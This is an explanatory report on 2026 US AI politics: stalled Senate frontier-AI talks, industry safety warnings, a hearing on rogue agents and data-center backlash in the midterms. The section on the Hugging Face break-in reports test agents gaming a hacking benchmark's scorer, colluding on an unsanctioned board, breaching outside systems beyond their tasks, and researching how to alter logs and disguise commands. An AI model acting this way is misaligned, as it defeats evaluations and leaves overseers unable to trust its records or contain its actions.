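These issues were hard to settle one at a time. A Democrat who might accept an override in exchange for a strong regulator would have less reason to do so if a judge first had to approve every order to block a model. Cruz would find a stronger regulator harder to accept without the override. Each side had good reason to withhold its concession until it knew what it would get in return, which may explain why Reuters' sources described nearly every provision as undecided.

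It is also unclear whom Cruz meant when he said there was no bipartisan agreement. He may have meant that he and Klobuchar disagreed, in which case more drafting might have solved the problem. Or the two may have been fairly close to agreement, with Klobuchar unable to persuade Cantwell and other Democrats. That would have been harder to solve, because Cantwell was not in the negotiations.

Republicans were divided as well. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina wanted the industry to work out its own rules first and suggested that Congress could later put some of them into law. Paul wanted a study. Hawley called for mandatory testing of frontier models before deployment in a September 29 op-ed. Even with Klobuchar's full agreement, Thune would have needed votes from Republicans who disagreed among themselves about whether Congress should act at all.

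### How much was lack of time

Senators cited both the schedule and the lack of an agreement. Barrasso pointed to the tight schedule and other priorities, and Thune to everything else that was going on. Cruz said a markup would have to wait because there was no deal.

Cruz's explanation fits the facts better, at least for the committee stage. The Senate expected to be in Washington for three weeks before the election, and a markup usually takes no more than a day. The draft built on a bill that had already been through committee in the previous Congress. The sponsors also had the whole August recess to work on it, and the pressure on them was growing. If they had agreed on a text by mid-September, Cruz could probably have scheduled a committee vote that month.

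After the House left in the third week of September, the bill could not become law before the election, whatever the Senate did, so senators had much less reason to hurry. A senator who made a painful concession on September 25 would have gained only a committee vote and given opponents a record to attack six weeks before the election. Waiting carried less political risk, and Democrats who expected to gain seats might even get a better bill that way.

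Kennedy's doubts about the lame-duck session support the same conclusion. Senators would be back by then with several weeks to work, so he evidently did not think more time would solve the problem.

### The signs of movement in October

Senators left for the campaign without a deal. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* noted in mid-October that Congress was out of session until after the midterms. Between October 1 and election day, lawmakers and companies did make several moves on AI legislation:

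| Date | What happened | Relation to the Senate draft |
|---|---|---|
| October 7 | Cantwell published a governance framework for frontier AI | A separate plan from a senator outside the September talks |
| October 7 | A House Democrat floated a draft bill on suing AI developers | A House proposal about liability |
| October 8 | Two House members saw a chance for AI legislation in the lame-duck session | They were discussing a kill switch |
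| October 16 | Politico reported that Anthropic was showing a draft bill to a few congressional offices | A company's own text |
| Undated, possibly about October 23 | Punchbowl News reported that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill, but that it was on hold | The Senate draft itself |
| October, exact day unreported | House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries declined to rule out a select panel on AI | A matter for the House |

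Only the Punchbowl report concerned the Senate draft. According to a headline from Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, Punchbowl's sources said that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. The headline is undated but appears on a page with items from about October 23. If it dates from then, it is the best evidence that the talks had picked up since September 29, and also evidence that they had halted again. If it is older, it is not evidence of what happened in October. No October report gives a markup date or mentions a released text. The draft could not have gained cosponsors, because senators can cosponsor only a bill that has been introduced.

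Remarks by two House members on October 8 were a more general sign of hope. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, spoke at a Punchbowl News event, MeriTalk reported. "Hopefully, in a lame duck, we can get something done," Guthrie said, adding that any bill would need support from both parties. He opposed both inaction and a moratorium, and urged lawmakers to focus on specific risks such as cybersecurity and bioterrorism.

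That approach was close to the Senate draft's. Johnson had offered on September 29 only to "continue to assess and further deliberate," so Guthrie, a House committee chair who wanted a narrow bill by January, would have been a useful ally for the three senators. But Guthrie and Lieu were discussing a requirement that developers be able to shut down dangerous systems, the subject of a bill Lieu had introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Lieu thought that targeted legislation had a chance in the lame-duck session but doubted that a comprehensive package did. The Senate draft was between the two in scope, because it covered a limited set of risks but also dealt with testing, court review and state law.

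Cantwell's framework, released the day before, was a weaker sign. According to MeriTalk, it called for standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department, and for independent audits before developers release the models it covers. Eight days earlier, Cruz had objected to giving the Commerce Department too much authority. The framework may have been an opening bid, but it showed that the committee's two leaders were still far apart on the department's role. Cantwell also had a reason to set out her own position, since a Democratic victory could make her chair again.

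The liability draft came out the same day as the framework (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). It would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages. Hawley had announced his own liability bill at the end of September, with no introduction date (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Both parties were thus now interested in liability, but these bills were separate from the Senate draft.

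Anthropic's draft dealt more directly with the senators' unsolved problems. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it would have the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, and it would override some state laws, including California's SB 53. Cruz had asked on September 29 for a role for judges and a way to deal with state laws. No report connects Anthropic's draft to the three senators' negotiations, and the Newsquawk headline does not give the subject of the disagreements that put their agreement on hold. If the headline dates from about October 23, a week after Politico's article, the company's proposals may have been one subject of those disagreements.

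The draft's reception probably did not make a deal easier. AI safety advocates attacked it as too weak, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would update the preemption language and reconsider the risk thresholds. Both the critics and Charlie Bullock, who was kinder to the draft, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, the House bill. One obvious reason is that the House bill's text was public, unlike the Senate draft's. Still, a Senate bill rapidly gaining support would also have been a natural comparison.

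### Could the talks have revived in private?

The recess could explain why so little about the talks became public. Committees were not voting, the senators were campaigning for themselves or for colleagues, and political reporters were covering the election. Staff can still negotiate by phone and email during a recess, so any agreement in principle between two offices might have gone unreported for weeks, or appeared only in expensive subscription newsletters.

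The three senators could still have released a text or a joint statement during the recess, as Cantwell did with her framework. Reporters were also still getting confidential material from the Capitol, such as Politico's copy of Anthropic's draft. The Punchbowl report, if it is from late October, suggests that the three senators kept negotiating in private and may have come close to a deal. Even then the agreement was on hold, and they published no text before the election.

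Schatz had said on September 29 that the Senate should come back if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election. Companies disclosed more incidents in October, including one in which AI agents had submitted a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia, but Congress stayed out of session. The administration gave hesitant Republicans another reason to wait. In early October, Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's new AI task force, promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so it might not arrive until about a month after this Congress ended.

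An October account of a bill gaining momentum may have been based on the near-agreement that Punchbowl reported. It may also reflect confusion between the Senate draft and Warner's bill, which opened the PYMNTS article about momentum, or between a change in the political mood and progress on a bill. On October 19, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the AI policy window "feels wide open," barely a month after Everett and Gold had called it essentially shut. Both could be right, because Hashim was writing about how strong a law had become politically imaginable, and Everett and Gold about whether Congress could act before the election.

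Nothing changed on that narrower matter before the November 3 election. The Senate draft was still unnumbered and unpublished, and the latest dated statement about the negotiations from any of its three sponsors was still Cruz's, from September 29.

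## Warnings from inside the AI companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code. Agents are AI programs that carry out long tasks without constant supervision. Lawmakers who called for AI legislation in September repeatedly cited the incident. In the second week of September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, and the heads of the leading companies called for slower development.

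### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag," a snippet of data that proves the break-in worked. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

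Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the test's developers had unintentionally included flaws that nobody could exploit. The agents looked for ways to cheat and within hours had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But their messages and reasoning show that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool it. The attack grew out of this effort, and METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing the answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to evade.

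The findings on oversight matter most for safety rules. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also researched how to alter or delete the records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent successfully disguised some commands as different ones. METR saw this only on a small scale, but an auditor who relies on such records would need a way to tell whether they are genuine.

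METR had unusual access to OpenAI, with some limits. Two of its employees and a contractor spent six days at the company, working mainly from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its editing decisions.

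METR's scope did not include how OpenAI handled the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI took responsibility on July 21. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

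Several bills followed within days, but probably not all of them were responses to the incident. Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models on July 21, the same day as OpenAI's announcement. Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill came on July 23, as did the FRONTIER Act, which had existed as a discussion draft in June. Congressional staff usually need more than a few days to write a complex bill, so the incident may have affected the bills' timing more than their content.

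Seven Democrats and three Republicans, including both lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, wrote to House leaders on September 15 to ask for quick action on AI safeguards. They cited METR's figures as evidence, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, and argued that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" by the companies. The letter also mentioned that OpenAI had not known about the breach for a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Johnson nevertheless canceled the House's Thursday votes, so its pre-election recess began a day early.

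### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence," meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and can improve itself.

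In the most quoted line, Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade," or by about 2030. WLRN quoted this as "kill us all in a decade," which would extend the period to 2036. Some headlines also dropped the first half of the sentence, presenting colleagues' beliefs as Coxon's own prediction.

Coxon gave shorter time frames in later interviews, which may have added to the confusion. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* collects several of them. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that under the most aggressive scenarios "things could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity." These remarks concern when people might lose control of AI, which could happen well before anyone died. Coxon also told CNN that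 current models posed no risk of extinction.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. Like Coxon, he thought the risk from present models was low and worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning such a system.

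Hubinger's 10% figure is a judgment and did not come from a published model or a record of past cases. It is useful mainly as evidence of what a senior safety researcher at a leading company believes. It covers ten years, so we cannot infer from it how likely Hubinger thought extinction was by 2030.

Sharma (2026) reported in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Jon Benton had quit Anthropic shortly before Coxon and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety." By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company and called its culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. If Robinson's departure became public only in October, the news came too late to influence the September talks.

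### The executives call for a slower pace

On September 12, four days after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. When others proposed slowing down in 2023, he did not think it made much sense, because models could not yet act coherently as agents or carry out serious cyberattacks. According to Sharma, Amodei now thought an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

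Amodei gave two main reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reported. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026).

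Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the "right path forward." Anthropic had already called for slowing or suspending development in June, and Altman had said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had also signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the development of AI that automates AI research.

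The executives agreed more on slowing down than on how to check one another's models:

- Amodei promised outside evaluators desks, badges and company laptops at Anthropic, with access mostly comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.
- Musk had suggested in July that competitors review one another's models before release.
- Hassabis wanted an industry-wide standards body to test frontier models.

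Companies could start on all of these without a new law, so the executives' appeal was not an endorsement of the Senate draft. But Thune, one of the draft's sponsors, told Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, that Amodei had called him to discuss AI safety before "sounding his latest public alarm," in Kight's words, and that they had also talked about the bill. This is the clearest known contact between a sponsor and someone who issued a warning, although Thune did not say what Amodei wanted changed.

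*Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that Thune also spoke with Klobuchar about their bill on the night Amodei published the essay. The essay may have prompted the call, but Thune did not say so, and both senators were about to return from a five-week break with a bill they already hoped to introduce.

### What the warnings changed in Congress

Reuters' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reported that the warnings drew a broader reaction from lawmakers than earlier statements by AI company staff had, including from members who seldom join debates about AI. Democrats led the calls for new rules, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. Kight and colleagues noted that until the weekend of Amodei's essay, much of Washington's debate about AI had been about data centers and their electricity use.

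The Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times also reported that concern sharpened after Coxon's warning. It quoted Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, who thought most politicians were hearing directly from an AI researcher for the first time. His explanation is plausible, but he is not a lawmaker. By then, lawmakers had also had seven weeks of disclosures about AI agents breaking into outside systems, which made Coxon's warning easier to believe. Coxon cited the Hugging Face attack as a "warning shot," so the effects of the attack and the warning are hard to separate.

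There is much less evidence that the warnings produced the Senate draft. LaCasse (2026) wrote in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to Semafor's sources, Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. Gold's Semafor article doesn't say this, and the bill was already under way before Coxon resigned. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while," and Klobuchar had promised to advance it right after the August recess.

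The warnings could still have changed what was in the bill, but they had not resolved two disagreements with Democrats that Thune described in the interview Kight published on September 23. The draft let companies choose whether to have their models tested before release, while Democrats wanted testing to be mandatory. Cantwell also wanted to let the Commerce Department write rules, which Thune worried would give the executive branch too much power. Thune said the threats were real but complained of "a lot of fear mongering."

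This account makes the draft look weaker than Klobuchar's description of it as "requiring" developers to work with government experts. Klobuchar may have been describing a different version or stating a goal. Kight also wrote that Thune's bill would require companies to report serious risks from frontier models and plan how to address them. Reuters did not mention a reporting duty in its accounts of the draft, and it is unclear whether Kight was describing the revised text or the 2023 bill.

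Thune said Klobuchar was seeking more Democratic cosponsors, including Cantwell and Chris Coons of Delaware, before reintroducing the bill. Six days later, three weeks after Coxon's announcement, Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled. The warnings may even have hindered a deal by making optional testing harder for Democrats to accept. No source says this happened, and some of the disagreements probably predated the warnings.

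### OpenAI lobbies for a federal law

OpenAI was asking for federal rules before the break-in. Semafor reported that in early June Altman met congressional leaders of both parties to promote a plan that included mandatory review of models. At the time, the industry was lobbying harder for a federal response to the growing number of state laws. OpenAI wanted Congress to build on existing state measures, including a relatively strong Illinois law that Anthropic also supported.

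Altman returned to the Capitol on July 29, eight days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, and said he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). On September 9, the day after Coxon's announcement, OpenAI emailed several congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation." LaCasse cites Punchbowl News for the email.

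In a blog post the same day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do (Reuters, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026). *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among OpenAI's requests. Such gates would presumably require a company to complete an evaluation before releasing a model. Lehane wrote that the policy window was open "for now" and that OpenAI intended to use it.

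OpenAI and Anthropic both warned lawmakers that AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether the Senate bill was a good answer. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI as the most supportive of the Senate talks. Anthropic was skeptical, as were Democrats and AI safety groups, who feared that the talks could produce a law that let the industry police itself.

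### The September 30 hearing

Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack on September 9, sending OpenAI 16 questions to answer by October 1. On September 30, a Senate homeland security subcommittee he chaired held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Hawley invited Altman, who declined. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties. Those meetings let OpenAI make its case without answering questions in public.

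Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that agents could now complete tasks that would take human experts days. The agents work so fast and do so much that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, Krishnan (2026) reports that Painter urged companies and the government to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents behave in unwanted ways. Several senators supported more public reporting.

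Other witnesses went further. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, recommended mandatory evaluations of models while companies develop them and use them internally. This would cover systems that a test just before public release could miss, such as the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, favored strict liability, under which an injured person would not have to prove the developer was careless.

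The Republicans on the panel did not all support Hawley's call for regulation. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China, while Ashley Moody of Florida asked about incident reporting. Democrats wanted mandatory standards, and Blumenthal dismissed the voluntary commitments that companies had signed at the White House the day before. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps. It could not have directly advanced the Senate draft, because the Commerce Committee was handling that bill.

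LaCasse reported that Sanders planned a closed briefing for lawmakers in mid-September with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators. There is no sign that the briefing affected the three senators' talks.

### Whose interests the warnings serve

At the hearing, Hawley attacked the executives as well as their products. He accused them of supporting measures that would exempt AI companies from antitrust law, let the companies collaborate and give them a role in writing their own rules. His answer to those measures was "No, no, no," according to MeriTalk. Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but he thought companies should pay for the harm their products caused. He was preparing a liability bill.

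AI companies that agreed among themselves to delay better models could face an antitrust lawsuit, because US law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. Amodei argued that steps beyond Anthropic's own commitments would need coordination across the industry. A company that slowed down alone might fall behind less careful rivals, and Coxon described Anthropic as trapped in a race largely for this reason. Congress could avoid the need for private agreements by imposing the same limits on every company, which would meet part of Hawley's objection.

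With his other complaint, Hawley revived an argument from the spring, which Chalfant (2026) described in *AI titans influencing regulation*. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, said the government should collect information from AI companies, but that the companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author." Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, replied that governments know so little about AI that rules written without industry might not work or might do harm.

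The Hugging Face case supports both of them. METR could investigate only because OpenAI invited it in and supplied the transcripts, so outsiders did need the company's help. But OpenAI also decided which dates METR could examine and what it could publish. A law could keep the access and remove the company's control over it. Hawley had some reason to worry, since AI companies were commenting on the Senate draft before the public could read it.

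Some conservatives suspected a political motive. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that support liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group supporting Trump's AI agenda, called the push for regulation "naked political activism," according to Hindustan Times. Coxon replied that the decision to leave was his own. Cruz's position was awkward because he also said of the danger, "This is scary stuff," and was citing catastrophic risks on television as a reason for his own bill.

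A commercial motive is a poor explanation for Coxon's warning. He had been at Anthropic for four months and company stock would not begin to vest until six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so he had no Anthropic stock that could gain from publicity about powerful AI. That makes him more credible about his motives, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are right. Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, so his warning was about where competition would lead.

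The executives' motives are harder to judge. Trump scoffed at the idea that an industry would ask for rules that could bankrupt it. A warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to take over the internet can impress investors as well as frighten lawmakers, and a single federal law could free companies from stricter state rules. Altman did say OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because of safety concerns. But the company may not have given up much, since its finance chief had told employees in August that a listing could come as early as 2027.

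A company's support for rules that would constrain it is better evidence of sincerity. Requiring models to pass evaluations before release could delay OpenAI's releases. Reuters reported that senators were also debating whether to let the government send auditors into AI companies, including those issuing the warnings. However, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI and others had privately warned lawmakers against steps they considered too burdensome. OpenAI was also the strongest corporate supporter of Senate talks over a draft that, by Thune's account, left testing before release optional. It may have seen a weak bill as a first step, or it may have preferred a weak bill.

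## Voter anger over AI and data centers in contested states

AI was already an election issue before the September warnings, mainly because of data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Technology companies increasingly looked to the countryside for the land and electricity these centers needed. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, August 2026) described how the building boom had united conservative ranchers and farmers with left-leaning environmental groups, who worried about drought, pollution and the loss of farmland. In New Mexico, for example, an environmental group challenged well permits for a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI were building. A Republican candidate for county commissioner there, a lawyer from a pecan-farming family, said farmers and ranchers were worried about their water rights.

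Elsewhere the main complaint was the cost of electricity. Opponents also objected to the noise and to how few permanent jobs data centers created. In one national poll, opinion shifted 12 points against new data centers between March and July, as Elliott (2026) reported in *The GOP'S Data Center Panic*.

On November 3, dozens of towns and counties voted on whether to restrict data centers. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 contests, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that the exception was Harwood, North Dakota, and that 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio. Another tracker counted 44 wins for restrictions in 45 completed counts. Many results were lopsided. Bans passed with 77% of the vote in Edgewater, Florida, and 82% in Alhambra,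 California, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser*. Towns with strong opposition were probably the most likely to hold a vote, so these results overstate opposition nationwide. But polls also found large majorities against having a data center nearby.

### Husted against Brown in Ohio

Republican Senator Jon Husted was defending a seat that Ohio's governor had appointed him to in January 2025, when JD Vance left it to become vice president. His opponent was Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had lost Ohio's other Senate seat in 2024. Brown called Husted "the face of data centers" because, as lieutenant governor, Husted had been involved in deals to bring them to Ohio, according to KJZZ's *Democrat Sherrod Brown wins Ohio Senate race* (2026). Brown's advertisements blamed data centers for higher electricity rates.

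On August 18 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaigns, sent technology companies a memo about Ohio's Senate race. *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive* (Isenstadt, 2026) first reported it the next day. The committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and said the race was tied, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried about Ohio's U.S. Senate*. It wrote that a party could not repair an entire industry's reputation and that the companies would have to do it themselves. It also warned that if Husted lost and data centers were blamed, politicians elsewhere would refuse to support them. KJZZ noted that NPR had not confirmed the memo's authenticity.

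The committee also told its candidates they could back limits on data centers, such as allowing construction only where local voters approved it, while opposing a complete pause, according to Mother Jones's *Republicans are realizing that no one wants data centers* (2026). Truthout's *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Begging AI Companies to Fix Public Hatred* adds that the committee advised them to stress making data centers pay for their own utilities. The widely quoted passages of the memo do not address catastrophic risk or model testing.

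Brown won, leading by 48.5% to 46.6% with 88% of the estimated vote counted (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances*). The margin was small enough that data centers could have decided the race, but so could several other factors. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the vote that the biggest factor was the collapse in Trump's popularity. Most Ohio voters thought Husted was too supportive of Trump, according to NDTV's *Sherrod Brown Flips Senate Seat In Ohio For Democrats, Ousts Republican*, which also pointed to tariffs and to fuel prices driven up by the war with Iran. Brown had also attacked Husted over a bribery scandal at the statehouse.

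Brown had lost by only about four points in 2024, when Trump carried Ohio by more than ten, so he needed a much smaller swing than most Democrats would have needed there. A good year for the party might have produced that swing even without voter anger over data centers.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

After Brown's advertisements began, Husted proposed a bill that would encourage states to make data center companies pay for their own power. In September he led the Senate push for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to keep households from paying for new power plants and lines built for data centers. The House passed the act that month by 417 to 3.

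Husted first tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on the Senate energy committee, asked the Senate to pass his own bill instead, and Ohio's other senator objected. On September 30, just before the Senate left to campaign, Republicans forced a vote. The Senate voted 57 to 43 in favor, three votes short of the 60 needed to advance the bill, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. All 53 Republicans supported it, along with four Democrats: Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia, and Klobuchar.

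Democrats called the bill optional because it would have required state utility regulators only to consider standards for making companies pay. A state could reject the standards and go on charging households, so any protection would come from the state's decision. Schumer said that no company would have to comply, and Heinrich called it a messaging bill.

Almost every House Democrat had voted for the same text, so Senate Democrats' objection can't have been only about its substance. The bill was too weak to do much harm, and House members who opposed it would have had to explain a vote against lower electricity costs. Senate Democrats had enough votes to block it, and passing it would have given Husted an achievement to campaign on five weeks before the election. Republicans also had a tactical reason to hold the vote, since its failure put Democrats on record against the bill.

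### Texas and other contested states

Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, called his state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025. In August 2026 he froze new data center connections to the electricity grid after requests reached more than five times the grid's record peak, Broadband Breakfast reported. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause on state permits existed in name only. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium, won the election.

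In Texas, water mattered as much as electricity. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected state agriculture commissioner since 1986, said ranchers everywhere told him that data centers threatened their dwindling water supplies, according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*.

| Race | How data centers came up | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | Brown attacked Husted's role in bringing them to the state | Brown (D) |
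| Texas, governor | Abbott courted them, then froze grid connections | Hinojosa (D) |
| Texas, Senate | Republican Ken Paxton proposed restrictions in August | James Talarico (D) |
| Michigan, Senate | Republican Mike Rogers dropped his support for building them and called for a one-year moratorium | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Wisconsin, governor | Republican Tom Tiffany attacked "Data Center David Crowley" | David Crowley (D) |
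| Georgia, governor | Keisha Lance Bottoms ran partly on a moratorium | Bottoms (D) |
| South Carolina, Senate | The Democrat tied Senator Darline Graham to the building boom | The Democratic challenger |

In four of these races, the Republican had opposed data centers or supported limits on them, and still lost. Elliott had predicted that Trump's enthusiasm for data centers would make such Republicans hard to believe. That may explain why Abbott and Rogers lost, since both had changed their positions. It is a weaker explanation for Wisconsin, where Crowley changed position and backed a moratorium under pressure from the Republican, Tiffany. If data centers had decided that race, Tiffany should have had the advantage.

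CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters in every Senate battleground opposed having a data center built in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans were also opposed, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

### Electricity bills and dangerous AI

Anger about data centers and fear of AI are different grievances that call for different laws, though news reports often treated them as a single backlash. A family whose electricity bill has gone up wants someone else to pay for the new power lines, and testing whether AI models can help make a biological weapon would not lower that family's costs. Someone who fears such a weapon gains little from a rule on utility charges, because the rule would not make AI models less dangerous.

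CBS News found that opinions of data centers tracked opinions of AI. Internal polls had alarmed AI executives and Republican insiders by showing that the buildings had become "a proxy for feelings about AI," according to Common Dreams' *Leaked GOP Memo Warns Big Tech That AI Data Centers as Popular*. Most Americans do not live near a data center, and the consultant Evan Swarztrauber told Broadband Breakfast that the buildings give people a physical target for their displeasure with a future they fear.

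Voters who object to data centers may fear something other than rogue AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers stood for the fear of losing one's job to AI, high energy prices and the power of technology billionaires. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard no one main complaint about AI, but voters told him they felt the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor on the same panel as Mamo, thought public warnings from AI executives about job losses and other risks had reinforced these anxieties, Mills reported.

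Some candidates campaigned on the dangers of AI. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that Ossoff used his victory speech to accuse technology executives of building something that "risks human extinction." Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had supported state AI laws as a legislator and made that record central to his campaign, won a swing House seat in Colorado. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning against local data centers and calling for a pause in AI development, Crowell & Moring noted. El-Sayed had said earlier that Michigan should hold off on data center projects until there were federal guardrails. Politicians could talk about catastrophic risk and win in 2026, but nearly all of these candidates were Democrats in a Democratic year, so the subject may not have won them votes.

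### What the polls measured

The polls asked whether people wanted a data center nearby, how much the issue affected their vote, and what they thought of AI itself.

| Poll | Date | Question, in brief | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, Americans | May | A data center for AI in your area? | 70% opposed | Truthout |
| Echelon Insights, Americans | June | An AI data center in your neighborhood? | 27% in favor, 62% opposed | Common Dreams |
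| Politico, voters | July | Would a candidate's support for a moratorium affect your vote? | Nearly half more likely to support the candidate | Truthout |
| NBC News exit poll, voters | November | How important were AI and data centers to your vote for Congress? | 23% "crucial," 33% a "major" factor | Nazzaro and Frazin |
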